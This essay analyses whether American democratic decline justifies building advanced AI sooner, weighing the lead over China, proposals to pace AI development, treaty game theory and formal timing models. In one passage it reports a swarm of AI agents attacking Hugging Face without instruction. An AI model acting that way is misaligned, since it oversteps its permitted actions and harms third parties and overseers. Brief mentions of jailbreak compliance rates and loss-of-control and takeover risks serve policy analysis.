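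The supposed advantage of a democracy building advanced AI first would shrink if AI itself weakens democracy. A reasonable central estimate is that about a third of the advantage would remain.

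## Does democratic decline justify building advanced AI sooner?

Democratic decline probably doesn't justify building advanced AI sooner. The best arguments for speed are about staying ahead of China, and they would apply just as well if American democracy were healthy. They are also better arguments for slowing China down and protecting American research than for building AI sooner. Democratic decline is a separate reason to hurry only if American institutions are likely to keep weakening over the next few years, and a recovery currently looks more likely than a breakdown.

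### Staying ahead and building early

The argument for staying ahead of China concerns how far ahead American developers are when AI becomes decisive, so a two-year lead would be as useful in 2040 as in 2028. For those who want to build AI before democracy declines further, the date itself matters, because they want AI to become decisive while American leaders still have to answer to voters and judges. They would want this even if China had no AI industry.

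A policy can serve one aim without serving the other.

| Policy | When America gets decisive AI | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Faster American research that rivals can copy | Earlier | About the same |
| Faster American research behind strong security | Earlier | Longer |
| Tighter chip controls and better security | About the same | Longer |
| An American slowdown | Later | Shorter |
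| A slowdown in both countries | Later | About the same |

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the lead argument. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting uses such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the "AI War". The investor Marc Andreessen has used the threat from China to argue against safety regulation. They stood to gain contracts or looser rules, which is a reason to check their claims, but they could still be right about China.

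Hardly anyone has argued in print that democratic decline justifies building advanced AI sooner. The closest published version may be *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI. It points out that a later arrival would give society more time to deal with other problems, but counts the position of authoritarian countries as a consideration against a later arrival. The paper is about where people should direct their efforts, and it doesn't recommend building AI sooner.

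One argument for building decisive AI sooner is that each year of waiting brings another chance that the United States becomes an autocracy. If decisive AI arrives before that happens, a working legislature can limit how the executive uses it and divide control of it. Those rules might not survive a later autocrat, but they would give him more to overcome. A government that was already autocratic when decisive AI arrived would have no reason to write them.

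The argument that democratic decline justifies building advanced AI sooner is respectable. It may be rare mainly because people who think American democracy is in danger are usually reluctant to strengthen the American government, while those who want America to win an AI race usually describe the country as a healthy democracy.

### The case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American lead in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition had no great advantage in troops or tanks over Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000.

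Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligent researchers could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the lead the coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War. He expects that lead to be enough to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear submarines and mobile missiles before they could fire.

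He writes that he trusts democracy because it lets people experiment, compete and correct their mistakes. A dictator with superintelligence could end that process permanently. His preference for democracy doesn't depend on Americans having better values, and he writes that he doesn't know what the right values are.

Aschenbrenner also wants America to be ahead because he expects a lead to make AI safer by letting the country slow down. It might need to stop for six months during very rapid progress to make sure it could control its systems, which he calls cashing in part of the lead. It could do that with a two-year lead but probably wouldn't dare with a two-month one.

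The Gulf War comparison leaves out weapons development and production, because the coalition had already built its weapons. A superintelligent model would first have to help design new ones, and then factories would have to make them. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) lists what AI-driven drones need besides a good model, including minerals, components, energy and trained military units. China is strong in several of these. Bauschard also points out that one country can lead in solving hard mathematics problems, for example, while another leads in robotics or in putting AI to use.

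His objection is weaker for cyberattacks, where the software is itself the weapon. Anthropic released a model called Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, and with its help Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A government that had such a model first could have used those bugs to break into computers.

Aschenbrenner expected power, more than chips, to limit the largest data centres, which would have favoured China. That prediction has not held up well so far, because China has the power but is short of chips.

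### Anthropic's two scenarios and the government's view

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) updates the case for a lead. The company expects transformative AI, which it likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, to arrive by 2028. In its good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by then, and democracies set the rules for AI. In its bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind, the Chinese state has adopted them faster, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres around the world.

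Anthropic fears that a close race between the United States and China would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and would make governments afraid to regulate. It also thinks Chinese developers take less care. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When American government testers used a common technique for getting round a model's restrictions, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. This result is weak evidence of how Chinese developers would treat much more dangerous systems, because it covers only current products, but it does weaken the claim that safety doesn't depend on who wins.

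The company recommends stopping chip smuggling and closing other gaps in the export controls, preventing distillation, and exporting more American AI. The first two measures would mostly hold China back, and none of the three requires American developers to reach transformative AI sooner.

A 24-month lead looks ambitious. By the Institute for Progress's figures, described earlier, America's compute advantage would give it a lead of about 13 months if distillation stopped completely, which is near the bottom of Anthropic's range. If each doubling of the compute advantage adds roughly three months, a 24-month lead would require an advantage of well over a hundredfold. Anthropic argues that better models will help build their successors, so the country with more compute will extend its lead. This may happen, but it is a forecast, and the American lead is still measured in months.

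*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, disputes seven of Anthropic's assumptions, starting with the claim that the next two years will settle the competition. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, and the date is now 2028. The criticism is a little harsh, since a system that arrives by 2028 could still arrive in 2027, and AI has improved very quickly since Amodei's first forecast. But people asked to accept large risks because of a deadline should want to know whether it keeps getting pushed back.

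Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict. Its paper has a gap that is important to this question. It lists four fronts of competition but explicitly sets aside one of them, whether countries can keep their politics stable through the economic change that AI brings. It assumes throughout that the United States will remain a democracy.

The US government makes a simpler case. Trump opposes slowing AI development because America is ahead of China and should stay ahead. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*, citing Reuters). This argument would apply to any leading country, whether or not it is a democracy. His administration also doesn't always prioritise keeping the lead. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, it has been open to selling China some advanced chips and has held back from sanctions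 on companies that distil American models, partly because China could retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals that missiles and drones need.

### Amodei's managed pace

Four months after Anthropic's paper appeared, the company's chief executive called for slower AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

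Amodei proposes three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits on how fast AI advances. Third, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

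Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead. Bauschard quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and explains that democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as they are ahead. NDTV reports that Amodei wants that lead to be "as large as possible".

These aims are compatible in principle, but the timing is awkward. According to Kumari, Amodei expects chip controls and better security to widen the lead over the next three to five years, whereas the swarm he fears could exist within one year. The lead available now is about six months, and he wants a year or two.

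In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely, because so much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. A unilateral slowdown could therefore provide more time than the lead suggests, though stretching that time to two years would still be hard.

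The project also describes ways the government could enforce a slowdown. It could order a temporary pause. It could require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving little for building better models. It could bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until nine months after the model finished training. Or it could cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors.

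AI Futures Project likes the last option best in theory, because it rewards companies for being safe rather than just slow. But it warns that a hostile government could abuse a system that depends on assessors' judgement, while a fixed share of compute would apply to every company equally. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a strong reason to take that warning seriously. In a country whose courts and legislature may be weakening, the fixed share is probably safer, even though it is cruder, because officials can't easily turn it against one company.

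### Rivals also benefit from speed

As long as Chinese developers can copy American advances, speeding up AI development in general makes decisive AI arrive sooner in both countries. This does not help the United States keep its lead, and it leaves less time to prepare for safety risks.

The best reply is that copying may become harder when it matters most. If companies keep their best models private and use them to invent better training methods, rivals will have less to copy. Aschenbrenner thinks that under those conditions, a lead of even a few months could be the difference between having systems about as capable as people and having far more capable ones. Building faster would then lengthen the lead as well as bring advanced AI sooner.

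That reply depends on security, and AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. Suppose, using invented dates, that the companies go at full speed and reach superhuman AI in January 2028, and Chinese spies steal the model a month later. The lead is then one month. If the companies instead slow down to improve security and reach superhuman AI in January 2029, China might need eight months to follow, so the lead would be longer despite the delay. Anyone who wants speed for the sake of the lead should therefore want much better security first.

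### A longer lead without an earlier date

America can also widen its lead by slowing China down. Export controls, protection for model weights and action against distillation all do this without requiring American developers to hurry. These measures also address concerns about rushed AI, because a longer lead leaves more time for testing.

Supporters of speed can answer that holding back a rival becomes harder over time. Smugglers find new routes, and China builds its own chips and can punish American industry for restrictions. Faster American work doesn't need anyone's cooperation. This argument has some merit, but it mainly shows that the controls won't last forever. If the lead will be easier to keep in 2028 than in 2035, that is a reason to build decisive AI by 2028 only if doing so is possible without unacceptable risks.

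An American lead in AI can also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to a lasting advantage. China's leaders could see this as their last chance to act.

Aschenbrenner recognises the danger. Once it was clear that America would win, he would have it offer China a deal in which America promised not to interfere in China's affairs and shared the peaceful benefits, and China accepted limits on dangerous technology. But that is also when China would have the strongest reason to attack, and the least reason to believe a promise that America could soon break safely. A deal would be more credible if America offered it, and gave China some way to enforce it, while the two were still fairly evenly matched.

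### Could a race damage democracy?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also show why the race is dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has good reason to start a war to stop its development. The owner would also be far stronger than its own citizens, courts and legislature. Losing control of systems powerful enough to win a war would be a disaster for everyone, including the winner of the race.

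Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, made a related criticism in 2024 of what supporters call the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a commanding lead in AI and uses it to set terms for everyone else. He thinks nobody knows how to control superintelligence or is likely to learn in time, so nobody would end up able to set terms. He wants countries to build AI tools that people can control, with safety standards like those for medicines, and not to build superintelligence.

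Tegmark's conclusion depends on how likely loss of control is. Someone could reasonably prefer racing to a high chance of Chinese domination if they put that risk at 5 percent, but not if they put it at 75 percent. As an illustration, AI Futures Project puts the risk at 75 percent if development rushes ahead at full speed and about 40 percent with careful American regulation, though it stresses its uncertainty about such numbers.

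Katzke and Futerman's point about democracy would hold even if nobody lost control of an AI. A race against a foreign enemy encourages secrecy and emergency powers. Aschenbrenner wants American AI companies to lock down their research and work with the intelligence agencies and the military, because he thinks China will otherwise steal what they discover. Each measure makes sense against China, but together they would make it harder for Congress, journalists and voters to find out who controlled the AI systems.

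Defenders of a race to build advanced AI can point to the Second World War, when the United States built the atomic bomb in secret under a wartime government and remained a democracy. The emergency's harms included the internment of around 120,000 people of Japanese descent, but the government later gave up most of its wartime powers. One it kept is the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. That power has not threatened American elections because nuclear weapons can't be used to arrest judges or count votes. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would be much more useful against the president's domestic opponents.

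### Whose government would get the AI?

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and the current presidential term ends in January 2029. If Anthropic is right, faster development would put the technology within reach of the administration under which V-Dem recorded the steepest one-year fall in American democracy. The extra year or two Amodei mentions would probably delay its arrival until the next president's term.

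The worst time for decisive AI to arrive might be the months before the 2028 election. The danger of a democratic breakdown is already highest around a presidential election, and decisive AI would give new ways to stay in power to an incumbent who didn't want to leave. Some people therefore think the usual argument for helping democracies build advanced AI first no longer applies to the United States, because helping America win might now mean helping an autocracy win.

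They have a point, but they may be too pessimistic about the present. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, according to projections reported by The Indian Express, so from January 2027 an opposition Congress should be able to investigate the executive and deny it funding. The next president might face less resistance from a friendlier Congress. Checks on the executive could quite possibly be unusually strong in 2027 and 2028, which would make those years a better time for advanced AI to arrive than 2030.

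Supporters of speed can also argue, correctly, that an imperfect American democracy is still much better than China's government. This justifies keeping America ahead of China, but not building advanced AI sooner, because a slowdown that left America ahead would keep the same advantage over China and might give the technology to a better American government.

The argument about when to build advanced AI depends much more on how constrained the executive will be at the two possible dates than on how democratic the country is today. For example, waiting would help in a country that scores 0.57 on V-Dem's index but is recovering, and would hurt in one that scores 0.75 but is declining.

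### The same premise as a reason to wait

On the yearly rates estimated earlier, America's democratic decline is more likely to end in recovery than in autocracy, so waiting a few years would probably improve the government that received decisive AI. The argument for building sooner is that a breakdown would be harder to reverse than a recovery, because voters under an autocracy may have no election in which to restore democracy. A small chance of breakdown could therefore outweigh a larger chance of recovery, especially if AI then made the autocracy permanent.

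Some people in the effective altruism and AI safety communities want a much longer delay, and their case starts from the same democratic decline. They point to a political crisis in the United States, growing authoritarianism elsewhere and AI companies they don't trust. They doubt that anyone in government would know how to stop a company if evidence appeared that it was building a dangerous superintelligence. In a few decades, they argue, people who understand the risks could hold senior positions, and a generation would have grown up with AI.

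They also ask how confident anyone should be in today's values. In 1492, Spain's rulers expelled the country's Jews, and their successors took part in the slave trade and conquered much of the Americas. Few people now would want those rulers to have had a superintelligence that perfectly followed their morality, and people five centuries from now may feel the same about us, perhaps because of how we treat farm animals.

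This is a good argument against making any generation's values permanent. As an argument for decades of delay, it has two problems. First, it assumes that politics will be wiser later, although its proponents are worried because politics has recently got worse. If autocratization continued for 20 years, the experts they hope for would not reach senior positions, or would have to be loyal to the ruler to stay there. Second, the United States can't delay AI for decades by itself. AI Futures Project thinks the country can manage a delay of about one year, and anything much longer would need China's agreement.

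Democratic decline favours building advanced AI sooner if institutions will keep getting weaker whatever people do. If people can use the extra time to repair them, it favours delay.

### A coalition of democracies

Several alternatives would protect democratic control without depending on when advanced AI is built. The Decoder article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June 2026 proposal for an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. It also notes that he treats the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny.

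A coalition could help with both dangers. Together its members make nearly all the world's advanced chips, so they could maintain a lead over China better than America could alone. And if one member turned autocratic, the others could stop supplying it. They could agree in advance to supply chips and chipmaking machines only to countries where independent evaluators had access to the leading developers.

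The United States has the most compute of any coalition member, but its democracy has also declined the most sharply. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would hesitate to withhold anything from it because it protects them. Amodei's second step also needs American support, since agreements between competitors to slow down could break competition law, and Trump has refused to slow down. For now, a coalition could probably do more about security and supply chains than about the pace of AI.

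### Capacity in middle powers

Democracies such as Canada, Japan and the larger European countries could build more AI capacity of their own. If a tenth of frontier capacity were in Europe and another tenth in Japan, the remaining democracies would still have some to expand if American democracy broke down. Having their own capacity would also give these countries more say now. In June 2026 the US government briefly cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and governments without alternatives could do little but wait.

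Building a true rival to the American developers would cost each country hundreds of billions of dollars and depend on American-designed chips, which the US government could refuse to license for export. More frontier developers would also increase the chance of an accident and perhaps the pressure to hurry.

Using models that anyone can download would be cheaper. Kumari cites Fortune's reporting that Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads from Hugging Face last year, more than American ones. Fortune also reported that some recent Chinese models could do about 75 percent of the engineering tasks in one company's data at about a fifth of the cost. Middle powers could run such models in their own data centres, though they would inherit any censorship or security flaws the makers left in them. Running them locally would protect a country's hospitals and offices from suddenly losing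 access. It would give little protection against a decisive system, because an open model several months behind might be useless against one.

The most practical investments may be in things frontier developers need and can't easily replace. The Netherlands has more influence over AI through one company that makes chipmaking machines than it could gain by training a large model.

### Negotiated pacing with China

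An agreement with China could provide far more time than an American slowdown. AI Futures Project thinks it might give us years or even decades. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI.

Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful. He contrasts it with 1980s arms control, which left each side with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI would be decisive, a country could win outright by cheating.

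Katzke and Futerman take a different view of what the two countries would gain from cheating. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side's first choice is for both to hold back, and each races only because it fears the other will race. The invented scores below show how good each outcome might be for America.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 4 | 0 |
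| America races | 3 | 1 |

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* to America on average, and racing 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half, so inspections that made China's restraint more certain could be enough for a deal. But if winning alone were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 4*p* + 1, which is higher however much America trusted China. The dispute therefore depends on whether a country would be better off as the only owner of superintelligence than in a world where nobody had it. If Katzke and Futerman are right about war, loss of control and damage to democracy, it would be worse off. Leaders who believe that winning the AI race means winning overall disagree, and their belief drives the race.

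Amodei expects only limited agreements at first. According to Kumari, he suggests starting with bans on certain dangerous uses, then adding tests for severe risks and a global standards body, and perhaps eventually limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a country could survive if the other side cheated. AI Futures Project points out that inspectors would have to find hidden data centres, and that a long pause could leave both countries with large stocks of idle chips, which they could use for a sudden rush if the agreement collapsed.

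Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both believe talks will go better if America is far ahead, and Aschenbrenner cites the American-led nuclear non-proliferation system. But that system mostly restrained countries weaker than the superpowers. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused and built its own bombs. The two signed their first agreement to limit long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. One precedent is weak evidence, but it suggests that a rival is more likely to accept limits that bind both sides than to accept staying permanently behind.

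China's initial response was hostile. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance. Some of that hostility was predictable, since the plan asks China to cooperate while America restricts its access to chips. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci suggests talking less about democracy against autocracy and more about what both countries stand to lose. He cites research that found negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against shared threats, though he admits the research didn't study the leaders who would negotiate.

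An agreement would also have to survive changes of government in Washington. A president who wanted to use AI domestically might welcome inspections of Chinese data centres but obstruct inspections of American ones. Evaluators who worked inside American companies and reported to Congress as well as the president would make obstruction harder, and the companies could start letting them in before China agreed to anything.

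## How large would the effect have to be to change the best date?

Democratic decline could move the best date for advanced AI by one or several years, but it would remove the case for waiting only if it were fast. On the illustrative numbers below, a five-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a technical catastrophe from 20 percent to below about 17 percent. Waiting is not worthwhile if that chance is already very low or if democratic control is disappearing quickly.

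### A small model

Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that a democracy controls decisive AI systems if they arrive *t* years from now. Democracies lose control at a hazard rate *h*, either because the leading democracy becomes an autocracy or because an autocracy takes the lead. They regain it at a rate *r*. *P* therefore changes each year by −*h* × *P* + *r* × (1 − *P*), which gives

*P*(*t*) = *r*/(*h* + *r*) + [*P*(0) − *r*/(*h* + *r*)] × exp(−(*h* + *r*)*t*).

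The first term, *r*/(*h* + *r*), is the level *P* approaches in the long run. The second is the remaining gap between *P* and that level, which shrinks every year.

Now let *m* be the chance of a technical catastrophe, in which nobody can control the systems. The model scores that outcome as zero, democratic control as *v*D and autocratic control as *v*A. The expected value of building at time *t* is

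(1 − *m*) × *B*(*t*), where *B*(*t*) = *P* × *v*D + (1 − *P*) × *v*A.

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose *P*(0) is 0.85, *h* and *r* are both 2 percent a year, *v*D is 1, *v*A is 0.5, and *m* is 20 percent if the systems arrive now. This value of *m* is a little above the 15 percent that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses in its model of two rival states, and far below AI Futures Project's figure for development at full speed.

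A five-year delay lowers *P* from 0.85 to about 0.787, so *B* falls from 0.925 to about 0.893. Building now is worth 0.8 × 0.925 = 0.74. Building in five years is worth more only if 1 − *m* is above 0.74 ÷ 0.893, or 0.828, so *m* has to fall below about 17.2 percent. Safety work would have to cut the risk by about 3 percent of its current level each year.

The evidence reviewed earlier suggested higher rates for the United States, about 3 percent a year for breakdown and 7.5 percent for recovery afterwards. Using those rates raises the break-even point slightly, to 17.5 percent, because the faster recovery more than offsets the higher risk of breakdown. This makes delay a little easier to justify.

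### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one thing and leaves the other inputs alone. *m* starts at 20 percent throughout.

| Change | *P* at the later date | Delay pays if *m* falls below | Yearly cut in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (five-year delay) | 79% | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| *h* is 7% a year | 62% | 8.8% | 15% |
| No recovery (*r* = 0) | 77% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| Autocratic control is worthless (*v*A = 0) | 79% | 13.5% | 7.5% |
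| Autocratic control is as good as democratic (*v*A = 1) | 79% | 20% | Any cut |
| One-year delay | 84% | 19.4% | 3.0% |
| AI ends democratic control half the time after arrival | 79% | 18.2% | 1.9% |

The hazard rate matters most. At 7 percent a year, the top of the range suggested earlier for an American breakdown, a five-year delay has to more than halve the risk of catastrophe. Removing any chance of recovery has little effect over five years, because few recoveries would happen in that time, but it matters much more for long delays. *P* never falls below 50 percent in the base case if recovery is possible, but it eventually falls to zero if recovery is not.

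Autocratic control could also be worse than a catastrophe that killed everyone, for example if rulers used AI to keep people in permanent servitude. Setting *v*A at −0.5 lowers the break-even point to 8.8 percent, as does raising *h* to 7 percent.

The case for haste is weaker in the last row because there is less to gain from putting a democracy in charge if AI then destroys it. If superintelligence would end democracy whoever built it, as the essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues, *P* has no effect on the outcome, and any fall in *m* justifies waiting. If about a third of the democratic advantage would survive, as estimated earlier, the break-even point is 18.7 percent.

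The starting level of risk matters at least as much as anything in the table. In the base case, a five-year delay has to reduce *m* by about 0.036 × (1 − *m*) to be worthwhile. If *m* starts at 50 percent, a fall of 1.8 points is enough. If it starts at 5 percent, it has to fall by 3.4 points, which is about two-thirds of the risk. Below 3.4 percent, no five-year delay is worthwhile, even one that makes AI perfectly safe. People who think AI is very unlikely to escape control can therefore favour haste even if their fears about democracy are modest.

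*P* can also rise with time. Suppose it starts at 0.6 because American institutions are weak. With the breakdown and recovery rates of 3 and 7.5 percent, it would then rise towards 0.71, and a five-year delay would be worthwhile even if *m* rose from 20 to 22 percent.

### How much safety could a delay buy?

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats this as the main unknown in any plan to slow AI down. His model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

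In one of Gan's policies, a developer first puts all its compute into safety research, then follows the full-speed path up to a year late. Its compute quadruples in a year, so by then the same progress takes only an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent, provided safety research is at least roughly 70 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

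A fall in risk from 75 to 8 percent would far outweigh the political harm from a year's delay. At that level of risk, a fall of only 0.2 points would be enough to justify the delay. But Gan fitted his scenario to AI Futures Project's judgements, so it can't be used to confirm them. If safety research turned out to be nearly useless, the delay would barely reduce the risk.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI by 2030 was about 17 percent under business as usual, and 9 percent if governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks. "Catastrophic" was a level on a severity scale, so it doesn't necessarily mean extinction or permanent loss of control. In the base case, an eight-point reduction would easily justify a five-year delay, but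 much of that reduction might be possible without any delay. The model should count only the part that requires delay as a benefit of waiting.

More time also helps with measures that don't depend on technical research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that democracies can't speed up legislation and changes in public institutions at will. Even if faster AI development speeds up safety research, advanced AI could arrive before the laws people need to use that research properly.

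### Bostrom's timing model

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a case for fairly short delays. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

He first compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching then increases expected lifespan if (1 − *m*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk *m* below about 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be about 33 percent.

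Most of the paper is about when to launch. Let *μ*₀ be the yearly death rate before AI, 1/40, and *μ*₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If risk starts at *m*₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *s*, the best delay is

*t** = (1/*s*) × ln[*m*₀ × (*μ*₀ + *s*) ÷ (*μ*₀ − *μ*₁)],

or zero if this is negative. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives about 3.2 years. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, it gives eight months.

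Launching early is best if safety progress is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough, or very slow, because waiting barely reduces the risk. Long delays are best when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace. Discounting future years of life usually lengthens the best delay, though it can shorten it if life after AI would be much better.

The model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only people alive today, but many people also care whether humanity survives after them. Counting the future generations who would never be born would make extinction far worse and justify longer delays. In a note introducing the paper, Bostrom says that readers shouldn't fixate on the specific numbers and that other important factors would affect which date was best overall.

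He also puts the questions of who builds the AI and how outside the paper's scope, though he accepts that they may be related to when. His formula would give the same date whether a healthy democracy, a failing one or a dictatorship built the AI.

### Adding politics to Bostrom's formula

It is easy to add the political model to Bostrom's by multiplying the value of life after launch by *B*(*t*). Let *b* be the proportion by which *B* falls each year. Repeating his calculation, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

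(*μ*₀ + *b* − *μ*₁/*B*) ÷ (*μ*₀ + *b* + *s*).

A positive *b* works like a higher death rate, because each year of waiting reduces the value of success. In the table below, the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a fifth each year.

| Political assumption | Launch when risk reaches | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| No political change | 9.8% | 3.2 years |
| Base case: *P*(0) = 0.85, *h* = *r* = 2% | 12.2% | 2.2 years |
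| Fast decline: same, but *h* = 7% | 19.6% | About a month |
| Recovery: *P*(0) = 0.6, *h* = 3%, *r* = 7.5% | 8.0% | 4.1 years |

In the base case, political decline brings the best date forward by a year. It would remove the delay only if *h* were above about 7.3 percent a year, when waiting would reduce the value of success by more than 3 percent a year. That threshold is just above the top of the range for an American breakdown, though the chance of China taking the lead could push the total higher. If American democracy is more likely to recover, politics makes the best date almost a year later.

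These results depend on safety work making rapid progress. If the risk falls by only a tenth each year, the political decline in the base case is enough to eliminate the eight-month delay. So someone who accepts Bostrom's way of counting benefits and doubts that safety research is making much progress has a real argument for haste.

### When a pause would be most useful

Bostrom thinks a delay is most useful just after AI becomes capable enough to launch. Safety should improve fastest then, because researchers can test the finished system directly and use it to help with their work. He expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then slower progress. In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach that level of capability sooner than planned, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

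A pause at that stage would be politically dangerous, because only a small group could use the extremely capable systems that already existed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country before AI could take over by itself. More advanced AI might not be able to undo the damage, since those people would control it. If *h* rose to 20 percent a year during a one-year pause, the pause would have to cut the risk from 20 to about 13 percent, whereas a cut to 19.4 percent would be enough in the base case. A late pause therefore needs outside supervision of whoever holds the system.

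Some of the ways that Bostrom says a pause could backfire are political. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, with less democratic oversight and a higher risk of a coup. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control and push society towards totalitarianism. His calculations include none of these effects, which would all raise *h* in the model here. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up some of its own lead, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a competitor catches up.

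A fixed date is also a poor plan if people will learn more while they wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that society can't withdraw once adopted, and finds value in adopting it slowly enough to stop if it proves too dangerous. In another version of his model, Bostrom makes the launch date depend on safety tests, with a quick launch if the system keeps passing and a longer wait if it fails. The date could also depend on political conditions. For example, a country could postpone deployment until its legislature had secured access to the systems.

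### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for growth

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose case for an American lead was described earlier, has also written a more general argument for faster technological progress with the economist Philip Trammell. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) studies the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

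Suppose the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology, *A*. The total risk is then the yearly risk at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels. Faster progress shortens the time spent at each level, which reduces the total risk if technology will eventually make the world safe. Otherwise, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed.

They then add a planner who can give up consumption to reduce risk. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the planner spends more on safety. Risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve. In their example, a ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65 percent. An added one-off risk of about 1.1 percent from hurrying would cancel this small gain.

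The result is less clear if danger comes from developing new technologies instead of living with existing ones. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, its arrival date doesn't affect the total risk. Developing technologies faster can increase the total if it makes each one more dangerous. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high.

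Hurrying AI because democracy is declining shortens the total period of danger only if something safer follows. The argument for hurrying is that political decline becomes more dangerous with time, so developing AI sooner reduces exposure to it. But the danger may not end when AI arrives. If AI makes a takeover easier, faster development brings a more dangerous period forward.

The paper also assumes that all technologies advance together, while a crash programme would speed up AI without speeding up courts and elections. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how dangerous this can be with an example in which the yearly risk is *A* ÷ (1 + *t*)². The denominator represents safeguards, which improve at the same rate however fast *A* grows. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^0.5, the total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14 percent, but if it grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the total risk is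 infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

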